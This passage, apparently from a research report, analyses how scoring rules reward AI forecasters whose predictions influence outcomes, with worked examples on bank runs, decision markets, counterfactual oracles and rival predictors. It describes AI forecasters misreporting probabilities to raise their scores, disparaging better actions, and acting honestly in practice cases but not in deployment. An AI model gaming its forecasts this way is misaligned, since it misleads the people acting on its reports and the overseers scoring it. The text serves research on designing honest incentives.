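The city can remove this choice by listing the risks itself and requiring the AI to give a probability for each. It can then multiply each probability by the likely damage and rank the results. The damage figures should come from an independent source, or from a separate forecast with its own proper score, because an AI that supplied them unchecked could still determine the ranking.

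A list written by the city will leave out any risk that only the AI has noticed. The city could invite the AI to suggest additions and have other people or systems decide which to include, but the AI could still keep such a risk off the list by not mentioning it.

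## A forecast that changes the chance of a bank run

Even when somebody else sets the question, the outcomes and the scoring rule, an AI can get a better score by giving a false forecast if people's reactions to it affect the event. A newspaper that prints a 90% chance of a run on a local bank gives depositors a reason to take their money out, and the withdrawals can cause the run.

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to philosophy, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence that does something by being spoken, such as a promise. In one of the survey's examples, a family buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school.

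The proofs in the first section held the chance of the event fixed while the report varied. Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption and write f(r) for the chance of a bank run after the AI reports r. The AI knows f, but the people who set its reward don't. A forecast r is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning it is still accurate after readers react to it.

The function f has at least one fixed point if it has no jumps, but may have none if it does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid outbreak exceeds 50%. In the paper's simple model, an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so every forecast is wrong.

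### One accurate forecast

Suppose the chance of a bank run after a report of r is 0.45 + 0.25r. Each extra point in the forecast raises the chance by a quarter of a point, and 60% is the only fixed point. The expected Brier score is

−(r−f(r))² − f(r)(1−f(r)).

This is the formula from the first section with f(r) in place of the fixed belief p. The first term still penalises inaccuracy. The report couldn't affect the second term when the belief was fixed, but now it can, and that term improves as the chance of a run moves away from 50%. The AI therefore has one incentive to be accurate and another to make the outcome more predictable. The table shows both, for this bank and for one whose depositors react twice as strongly.

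| Chance after a report of r | Report | Resulting chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 + 0.25r | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.45 + 0.25r | 65% | 61.25% | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | −0.23875 |
| 0.45 + 0.25r | 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 + 0.5r | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 + 0.5r | 65% | 62.5% | 0.00063 | 0.23438 | −0.235 |
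| 0.3 + 0.5r | 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

At the first bank, the best report is 65%. It overstates the resulting chance of a run by almost four points, but the gain in predictability outweighs the loss in accuracy. At the second bank, a report of 60% would be accurate, but the best report is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 80% and overstates it by 20 points.

The score itself creates the incentive to exaggerate. An AI that has reported 60% scores −0.16 if the run happens and −0.36 if it doesn't, so it has a stake of 0.20 in the run, much like the division head's stake in her product. The loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the chance of a run rises in proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore raises the AI's expected score, except at a fixed point of exactly 50%, where the AI scores the same whether or not the run happens.

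Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a general formula. If the accurate forecast is p, and each extra point in the report raises the chance by α points, with α below one half, the best report under the Brier score is

p + α(2p−1) / (2(1−2α)),

or 0 or 100% if the formula goes past those limits. With an accurate forecast of 60%, the exaggeration is 1.25 points when α is 0.1 and 20 points when α is 0.4. From about 0.44 upwards, the best report is 100%. If the accurate forecast is below 50%, the AI understates the risk instead.

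An AI can also improve its expected score by misreporting when a higher forecast makes a run less likely. Suppose a central bank lends more to the threatened bank when the forecast is higher, so that the chance of a run is 0.9 − 0.5r. The accurate forecast is again 60%, but the AI gets its best expected score by reporting 57.5%. This lower forecast reduces the lending and raises the chance of a run to 61.25%.

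The log score has the same flaw, although its infinite penalty for false certainty prevents the most extreme reports. The report with the best expected score is about 64.6% at the first bank and 82% at the second. Reporting 82% at the second bank makes the chance of a run there 71%.

### A bank with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues use a more complicated reaction in their own example:

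f(r) = r − 1.5(r−0.1)(r−0.6)(r−0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three are fixed points. The table compares them with the two extreme reports.

| Report | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The report with the best expected score is that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. The newspaper could instead have printed an accurate forecast of 10%, and the bank would probably have survived. Under the log score, the best report is about 97%, which makes the chance about 94%.

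An AI that had to report a fixed point would still have discretion. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, so the AI could choose either one without lowering its score, and its choice would change the chance of a run. Another strictly proper rule may favor the forecast that makes a run more likely. Under the rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke derive from the curve p², the accurate 10% forecast earns 0.01 and the accurate 90% forecast earns 0.81. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes removing the choice by having the AI report a set of probabilities according to a rule laid down in advance. In the simplest version, the set is a range. One end is the chance of a run without any forecast, and the other is the fixed point that readers would reach if they started there and kept updating the forecast to match its effects. If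 the chance without a forecast is 40%, the report for this bank is "10% to 40%". This assumes that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the individual numbers in it.

### When honesty is optimal

The convex curve G from the first section shows how common these incentives are. When the report changes the chance, the expected score is G(r) + (f(r)−r)G′(r). At the best report between 0 and 100%, a tiny change in r must leave this unchanged, which gives

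r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r) / G″(r).

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′(r) is the influence, which is how fast the chance rises with the report. G′(r) is the AI's stake, which is the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't, and G″(r) sets the penalty for small misreports. For the first bank, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.0375, the same error as in the table.

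An honest report makes the left side zero, so it can be optimal only if the influence or the stake is exactly zero at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a smooth and sufficiently spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that any honest report between 0 and 100% is optimal. They also prove that every strictly proper rule fails to make the honest report optimal for some f with a single fixed point, even though the world in that case dampens the forecast's effect.

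The same equation implies that, under the Brier score, the error is at most the influence times the report's distance from 50%. If each point in the forecast moves the chance by at most a tenth of a point, the forecast is never off by more than five points. An AI whose forecasts hardly affect the outcome is therefore almost honest. Oesterheld and colleagues checked the limit numerically and found cases that reach it exactly for influences of up to one half. For example, with an influence of 0.25, an AI that could accurately forecast 83% scores best by reporting 100%, which makes the chance 87.5%.

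### Scoring rules for influential forecasts

For a yes-or-no event, the questioner can make the error as small as they like by choosing a scoring rule based on a curve G whose slope is small compared with its bend at every point. An exponential curve has this property. If G′(r) = e^(Kr), then G″(r) is K times as large, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. With K = 25, an AI with an influence of up to 0.25 is off by at most one percentage point.

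The exponential rule penalises a small misreport near 75% about 270,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. They also warn that an AI trained this way may forecast poorly where the penalties are small. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential rule also always gives a higher score if the event happens, so the AI would always have an incentive to favour a bank run over no bank run. A mirror-image rule would reverse the incentive, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome to favour.

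With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For weak influence, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the influence. To see why the exponential trick fails, suppose the newspaper gives one probability for a run on this bank alone and another for a run on every bank, each with its own exponential penalty. Where one penalty is large, the other is tiny by comparison, so the AI can misreport the probability with the small penalty to influence the outcome in which it has the large stake.

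To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the Brier score. In each simulation, the chances of the outcomes were an average of five randomly drawn distributions, weighted by the five reported probabilities. They ran 1,000 simulations and stopped 52 that took more than two minutes, which left 948.

They measured inaccuracy as the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and the resulting probabilities. The average was 0.100, roughly what a forecast gets if two of its five probabilities are off by seven percentage points in opposite directions. The middle half of the runs had inaccuracies between 0.042 and 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point, which was further than it was from the probabilities it produced. The position of the fixed point affected inaccuracy more than the strength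 of the influence did.

The forecaster has a lot of influence in these worlds because only its report affects the weights. The worlds show that large errors are common when influence is strong, but they don't show how much influence a real forecaster has.

### Paying only for accuracy

The reward for predictability is the second term of the expected Brier score, so a questioner could try to remove it. Boeken and colleagues do this by scoring an estimate of the first term alone. They need at least two independent outcomes that follow from the same forecast, as when a hospital tells every patient the same chance of recovery. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, their estimated penalty is

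(r−y₁)(r−y₂).

Each gap averages r − f(r), so the product of two independent gaps averages (r − f(r))². A forecast of 60% that produces a 60% chance has an average penalty of zero, the lowest possible. At the first bank, a report of 65% has an average penalty of 0.0014. The AI can no longer reduce its penalty by making the run more predictable.

However, a run on a particular bank happens only once, so the newspaper couldn't use this method for a bank run. Where the method does work, every fixed point has the same perfect score, so an AI facing several could choose any of them. Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each action people might take, but this gives it a new reason to mislead.

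Chan considers audits, with an expected fine that grows with the square of the misreport. At the first bank, a fine of twice the squared gap between the report and 60% would cut the exaggeration from five points to one, but no finite fine would remove it completely. An auditor would also need a way to tell that 60% was the accurate forecast. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

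### Training that takes the outcome as given

The calculations so far assume an AI that compares scenarios, taking into account how each possible report would change the chance of a run and therefore its expected score. At the first bank, for example, reporting 65% would make the chance 61.25%. An AI that takes the chance as given when it picks its report would behave differently. Suppose it starts by reporting 50% at the first bank, which makes the chance of a run 57.5%. If it takes that chance as fixed, its best report is 57.5%, which raises the chance to 59.4%. It then reports 59.4%, and its reports eventually settle at 60%. At the second bank they also settle at 60%, though more slowly, whereas an AI that compares scenarios would report 100%.

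In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson, two of the authors of the bank-run paper, show that a common form of training works this way. The AI makes a forecast, the outcome y follows, and the developer adjusts the forecast in the direction that would have improved the score for that outcome. Under the Brier score, the adjustment is proportional to 2(y−r), which averages

2(f(r)−r).

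This is zero only at a fixed point. The slope of the full expected score has another term, f′(r)(2r−1), which rewards the AI for changing the chance of a run. At the first bank, this term equals 0.05 at a report of 60%, so an AI that follows the full slope would move towards 65%. Training leaves the term out because it treats y as fixed, ignoring the forecast's effect on it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient.

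Treutlein and Hudson prove that a forecast that follows this average adjustment in small enough steps converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point and the influence there is below 1. Training on single outcomes follows the average only roughly, and they don't prove convergence for that case but cite a similar result by other researchers. For the bank with three fixed points, a forecast that starts at 50% and follows the average adjustment falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The AI doesn't steer towards either result, but the bank may still fail because of an arbitrary starting value. Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle safest if it predicts only what it can't influence.

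The protection also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring forecasts more likely, whatever the reason for the high score. If the AI publishes each forecast and the developer scores it on the outcome that follows, the training also rewards the AI for influencing that outcome. This would push the AI towards 65% at the first bank and 100% at the second. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment with five rules because they trained on news events that had already happened. Developers can also bring the incentive back by accident if they try several training procedures and keep the one with the best total score, because this favours procedures that produce influential forecasters.

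Spreading the influence over many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts and pays each trader by a proper score. A trader's error is proportional to the trader's weight, so with 100 equally weighted traders, each has a hundredth of the influence and reports almost honestly.

This assumes that each trader chooses separately. A hundred copies of one AI might all reason the same way and move the average together. Different models may not be very independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their forecasting errors. Readers who consult several of these models may therefore all be pushed in the same direction, though shared errors are not evidence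 that the models coordinate.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle keeps the ordinary scoring rule and removes the influence from the cases that count. It works as follows.

1. The oracle writes down its forecast, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually people do. The system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows them the forecast.
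3. Occasionally the system hides the forecast. An automatic process waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so the answer can't affect the event in those cases. The original proof still applies, and the oracle does best by reporting how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed nothing. It also gains nothing from an answer that would manipulate readers, as long as it can't deceive the automatic process.

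The penalty for lying is smaller when the system rarely hides the forecast. If it hides one forecast in a hundred, a misreport of ten points lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0001 instead of 0.01. An oracle that only maximizes its reward will still be honest, but even a very weak second goal could outweigh that loss.

The answer can also be wrong about the world in which people read it. Suppose the chance of a run at the first bank is 50% without any forecast. The counterfactual oracle honestly reports 50%, the newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 57.5%.

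Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. If people saw one, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on the hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed accurate after publication.

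Heitzig objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer already knows its premise is false. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money wants to know what will happen now that a newspaper has published the forecast. The objection is weaker for a regulator who wants to know how sound the bank is apart from the publicity, because the 50% chance of a run without any forecast is then the useful number.

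The design also requires that, after the system hides a forecast, people don't put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second one had influenced. If people rely on the forecasts for important decisions, they have to go without one whenever the system hides it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read the answer that determines its reward, so the oracle can still influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for it are ones where an unlikely answer becomes likely just because the oracle gives it.

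### How a trained model could come to exploit its influence

If ordinary training leaves out the reward for influence, a developer might never produce an AI that pursues it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes four ways a developer could still produce one.

1. The model searches. Its designers may build it to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or it may learn to do so during training. A search that includes the effects of each forecast would find the 100% report at the second bank.
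2. Something other than the training updates selects the model. Developers may copy the best-scoring models and discard the rest, or customers may move to the forecaster with the best record. At the second bank, an AI that always reports 100% averages −0.20 and an honest one −0.24, so the dishonest one wins even if nobody intended to reward influence.
3. The model generalises from past data. On historical questions, an AI that reports its beliefs and an AI that does whatever raises its score give the same answers, because neither can change the past. They would differ only after release, when people read and act on their forecasts.
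4. Developers may build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradient updates at all, and the protection that comes from those updates would then not apply.

The usual tests on past questions can't rule out the third possibility. To do that, a test would have to let the forecast affect the outcome and then compare the reported probability with the chance of a run that it produced.

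Hudson's experiments do this in a toy environment, as part of a proposal to score rival predictors against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues and Chan calculated the best reports directly, and Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network with a single hidden layer. Their results establish what a score rewards, but they can't show how often a language model trained on that score would learn to earn the reward by influencing the outcome.

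*Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests training the habit out of a model in safe practice cases, where its forecasts influence simple AI decision makers instead of people. It also mentions the risk that the model learns to ignore its influence only in those cases. A model that could tell practice from a real newspaper might report 60% in practice and 100% to the newspaper.

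## Predictions for each option before a decision

A forecast of a bank run can affect the run only through what people do after reading it. Hudson describes one way to remove this influence, which is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose a central bank is deciding how much to lend to a threatened bank. It can ask for the chance of a run if it lends nothing, if it lends $1 billion and if it lends $2 billion. The second forecast takes a loan of $1 billion as given, so the forecaster can't change the chance of a run by influencing the size of the loan.

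A conditional prediction is a forecast of what would happen if somebody took a given action. In the Covid example, the policymakers' reaction made every forecast wrong, but a forecaster could give them two accurate conditional predictions: a 100% chance of an outbreak without social distancing and a 0% chance with it.

The actions have to be specific. If the central bank asks only what would happen if it "lends something", the forecast can still influence how much it lends. The central bank also has to keep the forecasts from depositors, who might react to them regardless of how much it lends.

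The central bank uses all three conditional forecasts to choose a loan, but it then sees the result of only that loan. Nobody finds out what the other two loans would have done, so nobody can score their forecasts.

### Disparaging the better action

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows how a forecaster can exploit this. In its example, which Hudson restates, one action succeeds with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives the log score for that forecast alone.

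If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it reports 20% for the first action and an honest 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second. The expected score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie halves the chance of success and improves the forecaster's score. The forecaster's record won't reveal the lie, because the only forecast anyone can check is the accurate 25%. Over many such decisions, this forecaster would be calibrated and would outscore an honest one.

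Any report below 25% for the first action would work equally well, because that report is never tested. Overstating the probability for the second action would not work, because the decision maker would then take that action and so test the forecast. Reporting 60% for the second action gives an expected score of −0.815, lower than honest reporting would give.

The log score rewards predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. If one action has a 90% chance of success and another has a 5% chance, a forecaster expects a score of −0.325 if the first is taken and −0.199 if the second is. It therefore does best by understating the first action's chance of success so that the decision maker chooses the second.

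### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule can't solve this problem if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast and the rule treats all outcomes alike. Under such a rule, swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the scores unchanged. No such rule can guarantee, for every set of beliefs, that the forecaster does best by leading the decision maker to the best action and forecasting that action accurately. This is true even though the standard allows dishonest forecasts for the rejected actions.

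The convex curve G from the first section shows why, at least for rules that score only the forecast for the chosen action. A forecaster that is honest about an action with success probability p expects a score of G(p). For a worse action never to have a higher expected score, G must never fall as p rises. But if the rule treats success and failure alike, G(p) equals G(1−p), so G must be flat, and the forecaster has no strict incentive to forecast the chosen action accurately.

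The theorem does not apply to a scoring rule that favours success. Under the rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke derive from the curve p², an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25 if the decision maker takes the first action and 0.0625 if it takes the second, so the forecaster no longer gains by disparaging the better action. However, somebody must specify which outcome is good. That is easy for "success" and "failure", but a decision with hundreds of possible outcomes requires a value for each. Hudson considers the second condition important because a rule that treats outcomes alike does not require anyone to do this.

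### Decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts from many people. In a prediction market run with a scoring rule, traders take turns changing a public forecast, and each receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Hanson's decision market runs one such market for each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best final forecast and cancels the markets for the others.

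In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. Prediction markets put the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader only corrects the forecast for A, the manager hires B, cancels the market for A and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A. The trader then expects to earn 0.01 under the Brier score for correcting A's forecast, and the manager has a 70% chance of an on-time project instead of 80%.

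*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a second example, in which a company uses a market to choose between investing in solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The trader can earn money by correcting the solar estimate only if the company invests in solar. An honest correction makes the company choose wind, which cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 0.11.

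Both a lone forecaster and these traders gain by influencing the choice of action. The lone forecaster prefers the action with the most predictable result, while the traders prefer the one on which they can most improve the market's forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the decision maker choose at random, with some positive probability for every action. Let d(a) be the probability of taking action a, r(a) the forecast for that action, and S any strictly proper score. After taking an action and seeing the result, the decision maker pays S divided by d(a). The forecaster's expected payment is

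Σ d(a) × (expected S for r(a)) / d(a) = Σ (expected S for r(a)),

where the sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the decision maker could try every action and score every forecast. It can no longer gain by influencing the choice, and an honest report is best for each action.

The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example. The last column is the same for any positive probabilities.

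| Forecasts for the two actions | Action with the higher forecast | Expected log score, chosen action only | Expected log score, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | First | −0.693 | −1.255 |
| 20% and 25% | Second | −0.562 | −1.479 |
| 50% and 60% | Second | −0.815 | −1.508 |

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. If some questions are more likely to be marked than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being marked and divide its mark by that chance.

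A decision market must give every action some chance of being taken if honesty is to be each trader's single best choice. If two traders disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report has the same expected payment for both, so the same reports are best for both. But their honest reports differ, so honesty can't be the single best choice for each of them. With a lone forecaster, the decision maker can rule out an action, but Chen and colleagues prove that this is possible only for exceptional forecasts. They think it is unlikely to be useful.

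The decision maker can read the final forecasts before choosing the probabilities, which can be any values above zero, as long as the forecasters expect it to do this and to divide their scores accordingly. The guarantee covers each forecast on its own, so a trader who returns to the market later might still mislead other traders and profit from correcting them. The guarantee also assumes that forecasters gain nothing from the action itself, unlike the division head who wants her product developed.

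### The cost of random choices

The decision maker must sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse. It can give such actions a lower probability, but the score after one is taken is then multiplied by a larger number. For an action taken once in a thousand decisions, that number is 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss has no limit if the probability of any action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

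They also calculate the lowest probability that a given budget allows for an action. It equals the largest payment for that action, before dividing by the probability, divided by the budget. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each point by which a forecast improves the Brier score over an initial forecast of 50%. The largest improvement is 0.25, which earns $250. With a budget of $10,000, each action may need a probability of up to 2.5%. If there are ten actions, the company then takes one of the nine inferior actions 22.5% of the time. Reducing that to 2.25% requires a budget of $100,000.

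The average payment doesn't change, because the large payments are rare. But they make the forecaster's income much less certain, which matters if the forecaster dislikes risk. The decision maker must also be able to afford the rare payments. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the market creator's risk to a third party.

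A larger budget doesn't help when one of the actions would be a disaster. If an action would cost $1 billion, taking it once in a thousand decisions costs $1 million per decision on average. Few people would take such an action if the draw selected it, and a forecaster that expects them to back out has no incentive to be honest about it. An AI could therefore rule out almost any action by forecasting a disaster, because nobody would dare test the forecast. Chen and colleagues admit that even their manager would not credibly hire the slower developer at random.

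Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability that they would take each action, although the score depends on it. Rare actions also slow training. If the decision maker takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, a developer needs about 10,000 decisions to get one example of its result.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something observable related to each action's result. The energy company could ask for forecasts of sunshine at the solar site and wind speed at the wind site, then measure both regardless of which project it builds. It could score every forecast and still always choose the better investment. But the scores would reward honesty only about the weather, and the company would have to work out for itself how the weather would affect profits.

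*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) still treats the results of Othman and Sandholm and of Chen and colleagues as a known limit on paid advice. It lists ways around this limit, including random choices, proxies and Hudson's method of scoring several predictors against each other.

### Paying the expert a share of the result

A decision maker that won't choose at random can ask an expert for a recommendation and pay the expert a share of the profit. An expert that receives 1% of the profit does best by recommending the most profitable action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what else the decision maker can get the expert to reveal if it always follows the recommendation. They prove that every payment scheme that never rewards a bad recommendation or a false forecast amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

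Selling shares at rising prices also reveals how well the expert expects the project to do. Suppose a project earns $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each share pays $1 for every $1 million it earns. The first share is almost free, and each further share costs one cent more than the last. The expert can choose between the two actions in Othman and Sandholm's example.

| Recommended action | Expected value of a share | Shares bought | Total price | Expected profit for the expert |
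|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | $5.00 | 500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 25% chance of success | $2.50 | 250 | $312.50 | $312.50 |

The expert recommends the first action because it makes the shares worth more. The expert stops buying when the next share would cost more than $5, so the company can infer from its purchase of 500 shares that it expects the project to earn $5 million. Buying 600 shares to appear more confident would lower the expert's expected profit by $50.

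The expert must not be able to bet against the project. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an expert who could profit from a failure by selling shares short might recommend an action that is likely to fail.

The payments give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value, but nothing else about the results. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected value determines the probability of success, but with more outcomes it doesn't determine the probability of each one. An expert that believes a project has an even chance of earning $10 million or nothing could say that the project will almost certainly earn about $5 million, without changing its own expected payment. It could hide a risk of bankruptcy in the same way.

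A bonus for accurately forecasting the full range of outcomes would bring back the expert's preference for predictable actions. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action makes all the outcomes equally likely, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. With ten outcomes, an honest expert expects a Brier score (where higher is better) of −0.9 for the best action and 0 for the bad one. If the expert's share in the project is small, the better Brier score can outweigh the expert's loss from the bad outcome.

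When several experts advise on a decision for shares, one whose information turns out to be useless can still expect a payment, whereas a prediction market trader who only repeats the current forecast earns nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's share according to how much the decision maker would have paid in advance for the information.

The decision maker must also put a value on the result before it can give the AI a share of that value. A company can use its profit, but a city choosing a flood defence has no such figure. If the city rewards the AI for the value of the property it saves, the AI does best by recommending a plan that diverts the water towards the cheapest houses, even if more people live there. The city could add a value for each person kept safe, but the AI would still have no reason to protect anything the formula left out. An AI rewarded with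 a share therefore prefers whatever results the formula values, rather than the predictable results it would prefer under the log score.

The city doesn't need a formula in advance for valuing every possible result, because it could wait and value only the one that occurs. The AI would then do best by recommending whatever leads to the most favourable assessment. Hudson warns that this can fail if the result changes the decision maker's values or its ability to report honestly. For example, a plan that gave the assessors a reason to hide flood damage could earn the AI a higher reward than a plan that prevented the damage.

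## Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson's way around the impossibility theorem is to put the same conditional questions to two predictors and pay each one for how far it outscores the other. Under zero-sum scoring, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With two predictors and any strictly proper score S, predictor A receives

S(A's forecast) − S(B's forecast),

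and B receives the same amount with the opposite sign. As before, only the forecasts for the action taken count.

A's report can't change B's, so for any given action A is scored by a strictly proper rule minus an amount it can't affect, and does best by forecasting honestly. A also gains nothing from an action with a more predictable result, because B's score improves just as much. If both predictors know that an action has a 90% chance of success, each expects a Brier score of −0.09. If the chance is 50%, each expects −0.25. The difference is zero in both cases, so the predictors have no reason to cause confusion either.

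The rule treats all outcomes alike, so the decision maker only has to say which forecast it prefers.

### The two actions again

In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action succeeds with probability 50% and the other with 25%, and a lone forecaster raised its score by understating the first action's chance of success. With two predictors, the decision maker must combine their forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more optimistic forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. The table shows predictor A's payment under the log score. Each pair lists the forecast for the first action, then the forecast for the second.

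| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Action taken | A's log score | B's log score | A's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | First | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | First | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Second | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Second | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

If only A falsely reports 20% for the first action, B's honest 50% is enough for the decision maker to choose that action, and the false report lowers A's score. If both report 20%, the decision maker takes the worse action and each predictor scores zero. Either predictor could then switch to an honest 50%, which would lead the decision maker to choose the first action and earn that predictor 0.223 at the other's expense.

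Adding a second predictor would not help if each received only its own log score. Both would score −0.562 by making the first action look worse than it is, and if either switched back to honest reporting, its own score would fall to −0.693.

In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor gives a single number, it scores best by forecasting exactly 70%, so the patient doesn't get extra care and the risk stays at 90%. If it gives a forecast for each option, it scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. With zero-sum scoring and an honest rival, the patient gets the extra care. A predictor that forecast a 95% risk with care would then lose 0.56 Brier points to its rival.

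### Why the better action wins

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can raise its expected payment by changing only its own report. Honest forecasts from both predictors are always an equilibrium, because no predictor can expect to outscore an honest, fully informed rival. Hudson also proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and both predictors forecast that action honestly. The proof for the two-action example has three steps.

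1. In equilibrium both predictors expect a payment of zero. Either can guarantee zero by copying the other's forecasts, and the payments always add up to zero, so neither can expect more.
2. No forecast for any action is above 50%, the true chance for the better action. If one were, the decision maker would take an action whose chance somebody had overstated. The other predictor could give the true chance for that action without changing the choice, because the decision maker believes the optimist. It would then expect a positive payment, which step 1 rules out.
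3. No forecast for the better action is below 50%. If A's were, B could report 50%. By step 2 no other action looks better, so the decision maker would take this one and B would outscore A, which step 1 again rules out.

Both predictors therefore report 50% for the first action, and the decision maker takes it. The same argument works with many outcomes and any consistent ranking of the possible forecasts.

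A decision maker may find it hard in practice to believe the more optimistic predictor, because that means ignoring half the forecasts whenever the two predictors disagree. Hudson shows that it can average their forecasts instead, as long as it has ordinary preferences such as maximising expected value.

Averaging the forecasts can fail with three predictors. Suppose the true chances are 70% for the first action and 60% for the second, but all three predictors report 0% for the first and 60% for the second. One predictor alone can raise the first action's average to at most 33% and lower the second's to 40%, so the decision maker still takes the second action and no predictor gains by changing its report. Two predictors acting together could get the first action taken, raising their own scores and lowering the third's. The decision maker can remove the bad equilibrium by picking one predictor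 at random and following its forecasts. Hudson adds in the preprint that averaging also works if the decision maker occasionally leaves one predictor out.

### Other rules that might do the same

Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and strictly reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee. The published theorem allows one extra term, which depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that this incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

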